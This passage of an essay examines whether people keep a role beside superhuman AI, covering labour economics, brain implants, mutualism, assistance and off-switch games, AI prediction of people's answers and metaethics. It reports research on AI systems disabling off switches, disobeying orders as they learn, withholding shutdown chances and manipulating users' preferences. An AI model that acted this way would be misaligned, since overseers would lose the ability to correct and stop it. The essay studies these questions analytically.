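The AI is 100 times better at proofs and ten times better at meal plans. If the number of AI hours is fixed, the person should plan the meals. The five plans she makes in an hour would take the AI six minutes, and it can write ten proofs in that time. An hour of her planning therefore frees the AI to write ten proofs, whereas she could write only one in that hour herself.

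Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses this principle to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It makes sense to leave the medical work to the human doctor, because the AI is worth more as an engineer. When he reposted the article two years later, Smith stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It requires some limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power.

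In the meal plan example, the person's wage depends on that limit. Suppose anyone can buy another AI hour for $1. Fifty meal plans then cost $1, or 2 cents each, and nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents for the five she makes in an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in meal plans, but her hourly wage can't exceed a tenth of the price of an AI hour. In Smith's example, too, someone who can cheaply buy more computing power doesn't have to choose between the doctor and the engineer.

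Smith replies that AI's opportunity cost, the value of whatever else it could be doing, will never become negligible, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI. But a high price gives companies a reason to build more data centres. Unless something stops them, the price will tend towards the cost of supplying another hour of AI, however valuable its best uses are. Smith points out that chip factories have become steadily more expensive, which would slow this process, but his argument requires the shortage to last.

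Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen in the long run if computing power could do all valuable work and kept growing without limit. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, measures a worker's skill by the computing power needed to replace her in the task where that amount is largest. For the meal planner, this is a tenth of an AI hour. In this scenario, wages tend towards the value of that computing power, or stay below it in work that isn't worth automating.

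In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level, whereas Smith expects it to rise for ever. Restrepo then adds AI systems that do scientific research. As technology improves, each unit of computing power becomes more productive, so wages can rise too, but they grow more slowly than total output and labour's share of income shrinks to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁸. The figure for computers is a speculative upper limit, but the conclusion would hold with a much lower one. Most income would go to the owners of computing power, who might gain political influence as a result.

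Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people any important work of their own. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. If AI did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half, the AI's half would grow with the supply of computing power and the human half would stay the same size. This would hold back the whole economy, so AI has to take on the human half too. People may go on working alongside it and keep some supplementary work to themselves because their labour is too cheap to be worth replacing.

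Companies won't necessarily replace workers as soon as an AI can do their work. While computing power is scarce, companies use it where it is most valuable and leave other tasks to people, and wages adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, companies automate each task as soon as someone finds that algorithm. Pay then falls suddenly for workers whose last remaining task is automated.

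A low wage in dollars does not necessarily make people poorer. With meal plans at 2 cents and proofs at 1 cent, the 10 cents the meal planner earns in an hour buys five plans or ten proofs, at least as much as she could have made herself in that time. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages can't fall below those in an economy without AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. This guarantee applies to workers as a whole, so some may still lose. It also compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all, so it doesn't guarantee today's wages.

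Korinek and Suh's results are compatible with Restrepo's, though they sound much worse. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. At first automation raises wages, because the economy needs every task done and people concentrate on the ones machines can't do. Later there are so many workers for so few tasks that wages collapse to, but not below, what people would earn if nothing were automated.

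Wages can collapse well before machines do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. They are lowest when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks, even though people are still indispensable for the rest. In another simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation but begin to recover in about the ninth year, once the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again. If enough tasks always remain out of reach of machines, wages can rise for ever.

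So neither model predicts that human work becomes worthless. But both floors under wages hold only if no other resource is scarce. Restrepo's zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for land and energy. Smith concedes this point using the example of horses. They never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but people found more profitable uses for the land and care that horses needed. He therefore favours laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can take. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy in which a fixed resource such as minerals receives a tenth of income. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

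*On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that optimists tend to imagine workers whose unwritten, strategic knowledge complements AI, and that most workers may not have such knowledge.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the conditions it was made for. One common assumption is that trade itself uses no resources. The meal planner saves the AI six minutes an hour. If the AI needs seven minutes to explain the task and check her plans, employing her is a loss even if she works for free. As AI gets faster, employing her saves it less time, but she still takes just as long to read an instruction.

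Comparative advantage is a good argument that people may still have work after machines surpass them, as long as AI remains scarce. It is a weak argument for symbiosis, because the partners gain by specialising, which means working apart. The meal planner and the AI working on proofs contribute nothing to each other's work. She is more like the SAGE operators, except that they did what engineers couldn't automate and she does what isn't worth automating. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the world he describes "we would not be missed".

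### Joining brain and machine

Some technologists propose to keep the partnership going by improving the human partner. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has said its long-term aim is symbiosis with artificial intelligence. He argues that people are already partly merged with their phones and computers, but that typing and speaking are too slow a connection. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging was probably the best case for humanity.

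In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a faster connection would not help much. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits of information per second, and interpreting them occupies a large part of the brain. The limit is how fast the brain can make sense of what it receives, so sending it more would not make people think faster. He also argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body, without the risks of surgery.

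Later research supports him. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated that people process only about ten bits per second in activities such as typing, speaking and playing video games. They expected a brain implant to run into the same limit.

In 2026, brain implants were still experimental devices for people with severe disabilities. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received his in January 2024. By the company's own measure, he moved a cursor at up to eight bits per second, compared with about ten for its engineers using a mouse. Neuralink had about 20 people in its trials at the beginning of 2026. Other research groups had turned brain signals into speech at up to 78 words per minute, about half the speed of conversation. These are remarkable results for people who can't move or speak.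 But the implants restored abilities that most people already have, and no published trial had shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better.

Even with a perfect connection, the brain would be the bottleneck, because the machine part of the merged person would keep improving and the brain would not. The arithmetic of the ten-hour job would then apply within one person. A competitor could run the machine part alone and avoid waiting for the brain. Someone might still have good reasons to merge, such as understanding more or taking part in what machines are doing, but merging would not make them competitive.

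The bottleneck would disappear if people could replace their brains piece by piece with faster hardware. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive this, but either way the result would be one machine mind rather than a partnership between a human brain and a computer.

### Mutual dependence

Licklider's fig tree and wasp have stayed together for tens of millions of years, because neither can do the other's job. In at least some species, wasps also lose offspring if they cheat. Charlotte Jandér and Edward Herre found in 2010 that trees drop many of the figs in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating, which kills the larvae. Wasps that carried no pollen were more common in species where fewer of these figs dropped.

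Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism, and not every mutualism lasts. In a 2006 review, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms wrote that one can end when a partner dies out, becomes a parasite, or goes back to living independently. A species can more easily live independently if it has another source of what its partner supplied. Some plants whose ancestors relied on insects now spread their pollen by wind, and several groups no longer house the root bacteria that once gave them nitrogen.

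A substitute can also weaken a mutualism without ending it. Researchers in Michigan found that root bacteria from plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years helped clover less than bacteria from unfertilised plots did. Breakdown may be fairly rare, however. Megan Frederickson argued in a 2017 review that mutualisms are sturdier than biologists often assume.

Today, AI systems need people to make chips, generate power and repair machines, and more and more people need AI to do their work. But if the first premise of the replacement argument is true, machines will also make the chips and do the repairs, and only people will remain dependent. The AI would then be like a fig tree that no longer needed wasps to carry its pollen, and nothing in the biology of mutualism suggests that such a tree would go on supporting the wasps.

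A partnership can survive one partner surpassing the other if the two stop being separate. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) raise the possibility in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that people and AI will become so interdependent that they form a single unit. Natural selection would then act on the combination and not on each part alone. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that the model for this is the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of all animals and plants.

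Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes a similar view in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He argues that such mergers have driven much of the growth of complexity in evolution, and he sees people and their technology as part of the same process. His view has some merit, since the present human population could not feed itself without machines and no machine yet builds its successors without people.

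A merger of this kind requires more than dependence, though. According to *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's report on a later article by Rainey, human-AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. According to the Max Planck Society's announcement of the same article, Rainey thinks a line of descent can generate a new component from within itself and later incorporate it, so it would not matter that AI began as a human product.

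Human-AI systems vary, but they don't yet reproduce as units. Children do not inherit their parents' AI systems, and a company can in a single day replace the model that millions of people use. Selection therefore acts mostly on people and AI systems separately. This could change if, for example, families passed down personal AI systems that had helped raise each generation. According to an idw press release on the 2025 article, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how governments and other institutions shape the relationship.

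If the merger happened, it could be very stable, but it would not necessarily be a partnership, because the parts often lost their independence in past transitions of this kind. One of the two ancient microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Its free-living ancestor probably had more than a thousand genes, while a human mitochondrion has 37. The cell can't do without the mitochondrion, which nonetheless has no control over where the animal goes.

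## People as the source of information about what they want

The fourth premise of the replacement argument makes no exceptions, even for setting goals. The usual reply is that people are the source of values, which can mean three things. Suppose a household AI system could sell a piano that its owner no longer plays. She is a source of information, because she knows whether she would miss it. Her wants may also set the standard of what is good, if her missing the piano is what would make the sale a bad one. And she has the authority to decide, because the piano is hers.

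If machines need people only because people know what they want, the need lasts until machines can work out goals that nobody has stated.

### A machine that gains by asking

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described such a machine in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), using a model now known as the assistance game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) summarises it as a game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows the goal and the robot must learn it as they interact. Both players do well only if things go well for the human. The robot can learn by watching as well as by asking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists as a principle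 of these games that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed that an AI can have an incentive to leave the switch working if it is unsure what a person wants. The AI in their model can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or stop it. Someone who knows what she wants will stop the AI only when the plan is bad for her, so waiting helps the AI avoid mistakes.

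Suppose selling the piano is worth +10 if the owner wants it gone and −10 if she doesn't, while keeping it is worth 0. The AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants it gone. Selling without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI asks first and she knows what she wants, it sells only if she wants the piano gone, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, or 4 more than selling without asking.

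If the AI is 99 per cent sure, selling without asking yields 9.8 and asking first yields 9.9, so even a small delay cancels the gain. The owner might also misread the question or answer it in a bad mood. If she gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, asking yields about 9.4, which is less than selling without asking.

| Chance that she wants it sold | Selling without asking | Asking, if she never errs | Asking, if she errs 5% of the time |
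|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Let *p* be the chance that she wants the piano sold and *e* the chance that she answers wrongly. Selling yields 10(2*p* − 1) and asking yields 10(*p* − *e*), so asking is better only if

1 − *p* > *e*.

An AI should ask a person what she wants only while it is more likely than she is to be wrong about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the child does not, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

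The simple rule assumes that an unwanted sale loses as much as a wanted sale gains. If a wanted sale gains 10 but an unwanted one loses 1,000, an AI that is 99 per cent sure she wants to sell would lose 0.1 on average by selling without asking. It would gain about 8.9 by asking first, even if she answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time. An AI should therefore keep asking about grave and irreversible decisions long after it has stopped asking about small ones.

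Designers can't preserve the human role by keeping an AI unsure of what people want without making it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same dilemma. An AI that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, but one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that an AI dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

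### What happens as the machine learns

The off-switch game covers a single decision. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders from the same person. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she wants, then does whatever seems best for her, even if she ordered something else. They proved that unless the person is perfectly rational, the best possible robot will sometimes disobey her.

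The robot has an advantage because the pattern of many orders is more reliable than a single order, which may be a slip. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. A more erratic person was harder to learn from, but the robot eventually gained more by disregarding her errors.

By then, the robot would do the same things without her orders, so in this model she is no longer a source of information about what she wants.

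She may still know facts that the AI lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an AI that knew someone's preferences perfectly could choose disastrously if it lacked information that she has. For instance, the owner of the piano might have promised it to her niece. Such knowledge, like a doctor's private information about a patient, helps only until the AI has it too.

Private information can also give an AI a reason not to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models an AI that knows things a person doesn't. Sometimes the best strategy is for the AI not to give her the chance to switch it off, even if she is perfectly rational, because she might stop a good plan for lack of information. Letting the two communicate a little can even make the AI defer to her less.

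### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised an objection to assistance games that they call the problem of fully updated deference. The AI defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But if it expects to do better by studying them until it has learned all it can and then acting on its own conclusions, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

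Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded part of this. In their model the AI learns only from the person's decision about the switch, and they wrote that with other sources of information it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. This could happen in the piano example. When the AI is 60 per cent sure, asking an owner who errs 5 per cent of the time yields 5.5. Watching her until it is certain would yield 6, so it should watch instead if the drawbacks of watching exceed those of asking by less than 0.5.

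If the AI learns what people really want, they lose only their role as a source of information. A flawed method of learning is the greater danger, because the AI could settle on the wrong goal and stop treating people's objections as new information. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the deliberately absurd example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It would ask people which colour they like, but their answer would not make it give up the paperclips.

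In a short exchange with Yudkowsky in Alexander's post, Russell replies that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero from the start. If the AI's final goal were only slightly wrong, he adds, people would still be far better off than they would be on their own. Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values. Alexander concludes that they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human preferences that nobody can correct.

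That disagreement matters a great deal for safety, but much less for whether people keep their role as informants. Russell says that an AI prefers to announce its plan and wait unless it already knows what the person will decide, in which case it is indifferent to asking. So even on his account, asking loses its value once the AI can predict the answer. An AI also doesn't have to keep consulting people to serve them well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that benefiting people and remaining responsive to their control are logically independent.

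### How well AI predicts people's answers

The best recent evidence on prediction comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the researchers have since revised using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and took part in experiments. The researchers then had the model answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, as each participant would, without access to that participant's own answers to those questions. Two weeks later, they asked the participants the same questions again.

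| Method of prediction | Answers that matched the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| AI given the interview | 69.4% |
| AI given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller AI, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

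The AI with both the interview and the survey answers closed two-thirds of the accuracy gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. The smaller model closed nearly four-fifths of it, with the help of other people's answers to the same questions. Asking the person is still more accurate than using either model, but no longer by much.

An AI could predict someone's answer to a question better than her own previous answer does, because both of her answers can contain slips. Suppose every question had two possible answers and each person, asked twice, gave her usual one 88 per cent of the time. Her two answers would then agree in about 79 per cent of cases, but an AI that always predicted her usual answer would be right 88 per cent of the time.

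An AI still has to ask people many other questions before it can make these predictions, but it may need much less than two hours of answers. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

An earlier and larger set of tests was much less favourable to AI. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", AI models told to answer as particular people, from each person's replies to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about hiring by algorithm or whether they would share a news article. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, one given no information about the person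 scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and people averaged only 0.20, so the twins poorly predicted who would answer higher or lower than others.

Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. Peng and colleagues put people in new situations, whereas the General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people tend to mention when they talk about their lives. The choice of model mattered less than one might expect in Peng and colleagues' study, which mostly used GPT-4.1. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

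However, Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests with Opus 5.5 and reported a better result. When the simulation was given only demographic facts about a person, it agreed with that person 61 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation, based on no particular person, 75 per cent of the time. When it was given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time.

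AI also does not make full use of the information it already has. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the same pool of people as Peng and colleagues. Replacing the full record of a person's answers with a representation that picked out the relevant ones raised the share of exact matches from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent in one round of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent in another. The model was small (GPT-5.4-nano), and the participants did not have to answer any more questions.

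So far, though, there is little sign that AI can learn what people want just by observing them. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire using a person's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more of them did not reliably help. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were old by 2026 standards, and posts written for friends are a narrow sample of behaviour.

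AI tends to be worst at predicting unusual people. Di Cursi and colleagues found that predictions were too moderate for people with very high or very low scores. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Park and colleagues found that accuracy varied less by education and income when the AI had the interview and survey answers, so better information may reduce this problem. Until it does, an AI that stops asking people what they want because its average accuracy is high will make most of its mistakes about people who differ from the average.

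### Preferences that change

The assistance games described so far treat a person's preferences as fixed. But the owner of the piano might decide to keep it because a grandchild wants lessons. Suppose the AI was 99 per cent sure last year that she wanted the piano gone, and one person in ten changes their mind about something like this within a year. The AI should now be about 89 per cent sure. Asking her is worth about 0.6 again, even if she answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time.

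People therefore have a recurring role in telling the AI what they want as their preferences change. How often the AI has to ask depends on how well it predicts the changes, and many of them have visible causes. An AI that knew about the grandchild might not need to ask.

An AI might also cause changes in what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard model of an AI's decisions to preferences that vary over time. It finds that common training methods, including those for recommendation systems, may reward an AI for influencing what its users want or for locking their preferences in place. For example, a household AI could spend a month describing its owner's piano as clutter and then ask her whether to sell it. Her answer would be sincere, but it would mostly reflect how well the AI's persuasion had worked. Information alone can't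 settle whether the AI should serve her earlier wishes or her later ones, since that depends on what is good for her.

### Preferences formed by choosing

Some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a utility function, a single scale that ranks all her options, even though they allow for uncertainty about which one. Alexander similarly argues that people want something under one description and oppose it under another, or want it without wanting its consequences.

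If the owner has never thought about selling the piano, her past may not contain an answer. The AI could still predict how she would decide, because people's choices depend on the available options in partly regular ways. In the attraction effect, for example, adding a clearly worse version of one option makes people more likely to choose the original. Peng and colleagues' twins failed to reproduce this effect, which is evidence that those models missed part of how people choose. But psychologists know the effect well, and a better model could presumably learn it.

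An AI can only go so far in predicting what someone wants if her answer could go either way. Suppose a woman would keep her piano if the AI asked her on a Sunday, when the house is full, but sell it if the AI asked on a Monday. She may have no settled wish for the AI to discover, and the AI would determine her answer by choosing when to ask. Her decision would still settle the matter because she has the right to make it, even if it gives the AI no information about what she already wanted.

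### Bad reports and false certainty

People also describe their preferences badly, which makes them easier to replace in the off-switch game because an unreliable answer is worth less. Park and colleagues' economic games, in which participants divided real money or decided whether to trust each other, suggest that self-description can reveal little about what people will choose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's predictions from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice in each game. Yet the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21 and correlated with them at 0.90.

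So people had fairly stable ways of playing that the AI did not learn from two hours of talk and surveys. Their earlier choices would probably have been a better guide. For preferences of this kind, an AI needs a record of what people do, which it can collect without asking them anything.

Behaviour doesn't show which actions were mistakes. Alexander wrote and rewrote his post several times, frowning and occasionally cursing, and wonders whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. Someone has to give the AI a rule for telling wishes from errors. If the rule is wrong, more data can make the AI more confident without making it more accurate.

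The best reason to keep asking people what they want is that an AI's model of their preferences may be wrong or incomplete. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programmer's error in that model can remove the AI's incentive to follow a shutdown instruction. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. A household AI, for example, might consider a piano's price, its size and how often anyone plays it, but be unable to represent that it belonged to the owner's mother. In the simulations, including things the person didn't care about did much less harm than leaving out things they did.

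Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure in many cases like this but is right in only 80 per cent of them. By its own estimate, acting alone yields 9.8 and asking a person who errs 5 per cent of the time yields 9.4. In fact, acting alone yields 6 and asking yields 7.5. The AI can't detect this from its own probabilities because those probabilities are wrong.

Milli and colleagues propose a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) regardless of its own estimate of what the person wants, and checks whether each one fits its model. If the orders often don't fit, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This catches some errors, but only because a designer decided in advance that the person's orders should count against the robot's estimate.

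Checking an AI's understanding of what people want therefore requires people, even when the AI rarely needs to ask them. Every accuracy figure in these studies comes from comparing a prediction with what somebody said or did. But a sample of people is enough for that, as it was for Park and colleagues, and the sample can shrink as the AI's record improves. It need not include the piano's owner. If the AI predicts people like her more reliably than they answer for themselves, her knowledge of her own wishes is no longer a sufficient reason to ask her before selling the piano.

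## People as the standard of what is good

A household AI might predict a piano owner's wishes better than she can report them, but it would still be predicting *her* wishes. If selling the piano is bad because she would miss it, then her attitude decides which prediction is correct, and no machine can outdo her at that. Defenders of a lasting human role can turn this into a general argument:

1. Outcomes are good only because people value them, or would value them on reflection.
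2. A machine can come closer to what people value, but there is nothing beyond that for it to reach.
3. A partnership whose standard of success comes from people will always need people.

If all this is true, people keep a permanent place even when machines do everything else better. The first premise belongs to metaethics, which asks what makes moral claims true. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether those things are holy because the gods love them. Anyone who accepts the argument above must hold that things are good because people love them.

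### What people would want under better conditions

On the simplest theory of this kind, what is good for someone is whatever she wants now. Yudkowsky (2004) gives a counterexample in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Philosophers who base value on people's attitudes therefore usually appeal to what people would want if they knew more or thought more clearly.

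In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), the online republication of a 1989 paper, David Lewis proposes that values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. To value a thing, he says, is to want to want it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug does not value the drug. Conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with the thing as imagination allows. Lewis also asks who "we" are. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) describes this as a recurring problem, because people may not all respond alike and the theory then has to say whose response counts.

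Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory of 1952 avoids the problem by appealing to an imaginary judge. The judge knows every non-moral fact and can picture it vividly, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. As the philosopher Jason Kawall explains, an act is right because this judge would favour it, so the judge does more than detect that it is right. No real person comes close to meeting these conditions, and a machine might meet several of them better. Only the requirement that the judge be otherwise normal clearly connects the standard with human beings.

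Lewis's paper first appeared beside one by Michael Smith in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). On Smith's account, an act is right if the person would want to do it after deliberating according to principles of reason. He compares caring about justice with loving Leningrad. People who love Leningrad because they grew up there don't think a Berliner is mistaken to love Berlin, but people who care about justice think someone indifferent to it is mistaken. They therefore treat morality as something reason requires of everyone. One possible requirement is that anyone who can relieve another's pain has some reason to do so.

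If this is correct, the standard is what any rational creature would want, and human beings have no special place in it. A machine that reasoned well enough would reach the same conclusions without asking anyone. Michael Smith concedes that there may be no such principles, in which case every claim that an act is right would be false unless philosophers settled for a weaker, relativist notion of rightness. Lewis thought that calling the disposition to value the right things a kind of "rationality" was just juggling terms.

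Constructivists hold that value comes from the standpoint of those who value. Andrea Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes Sharon Street's definition, by which a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. The piano owner has a reason to keep her piano if that judgement fits the rest of what she values. By the same definition, someone with perfectly consistent values who doesn't care about the suffering of others has no reason to relieve it. Kantian constructivists reject that result. They hold that moral reasons come from our nature as rational agents and bind all rational beings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*.

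Moral realists deny the first premise. They hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, just as 7 is prime. A better reasoner could then discover what is good as it might discover a proof. It would still need facts about people, since it can't prevent suffering without knowing what hurts. It would also need some moral judgements to start from, and human intuitions may be the only ones available. Street argues against realists that evolution shaped those intuitions through their effects on survival and reproduction, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched independent moral truths.

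| Theory | What makes something good or right | Are human beings essential to the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional theory | What "we" would value under ideal conditions | Yes, if "we" are human beings |
| Ideal-observer theory | What an impartial, fully informed judge would favour | Only if the judge has to be humanly normal |
| Rationalist dispositional theory | What anyone would want after reasoning well | No |
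| Street's constructivism | What fits a valuer's other judgements about reasons | Only for human beings' own reasons |
| Kantian constructivism | What rational agency requires | No |
| Moral realism | Facts that don't depend on attitudes | No |

So the first premise needs a theory like Lewis's or Street's, and even these help the argument less than they seem to. Fred is seldom wrong about what he wants now, but he can easily be wrong about what he would want after imagining every alternative in full, and a machine might be able to work that out. The more a theory idealises people to make its conclusions believable, the less actual people know about the standard they are supposed to supply. On such a theory, a machine could not surpass ideal human judgement, but it could surpass the judgement of everyone alive.

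### The metre bar

Suppose the first premise is true anyway. People would then be like the metal bar, kept in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris, that defined the metre from 1889 to 1960. The metre was the distance between two lines on the bar at the temperature of melting ice, so no instrument could be better than the bar at being a metre long. But the bar itself was not used to measure things. Engineers and surveyors used instruments calibrated against it through a chain of copies, and the bar stayed locked away nearly all the time.

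The third premise leaves out this difference between supplying a standard and applying it. If people are the standard, a machine that designs a hospital succeeds only if people would value the hospital on reflection. It doesn't follow that any of them has to draw, check or see the plans. On a realist view, people have an even weaker position, because they respond more or less reliably to something outside themselves, as thermometers do, and a better instrument can replace them.

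A standard can also be replaced. In 1960 an international conference stopped defining the metre by a metal bar and redefined it by the wavelength of light from krypton atoms, which laboratories could reproduce more precisely. In 1983 another conference based it on the speed of light. By the old definition the bar was still exactly one metre long, but its users had found a standard that suited them better. Similarly, even if a theory makes people the standard of value, someone could still build a machine with a different goal. The theory only implies that the outcome would be bad.

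Unlike the bar, people benefit when things go well by their own standard, and they can object when things go badly. These differences matter a great deal to how machines should treat people and to who may overrule whom, but they don't show that people still contribute to the thinking. Another difference may show that. People keep changing, partly through their own decisions, whereas the makers of the bar chose an alloy that would hardly change.

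### A machine that works out what humanity would want

Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is a good test of whether the people who supply the standard have anything left to do. The AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It would model each person's mind and estimate how her wishes would develop as she learned, reflected and argued with others. Then it would look for wishes that these extrapolated people shared.

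Three things should make the AI more cautious. *Spread* means that the AI can't predict a single answer, because a person's wishes could develop in several ways. *Muddle* means that the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is today. Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

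*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the result with pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would agree on reflection that an AI should not turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best topping. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of topping to them.

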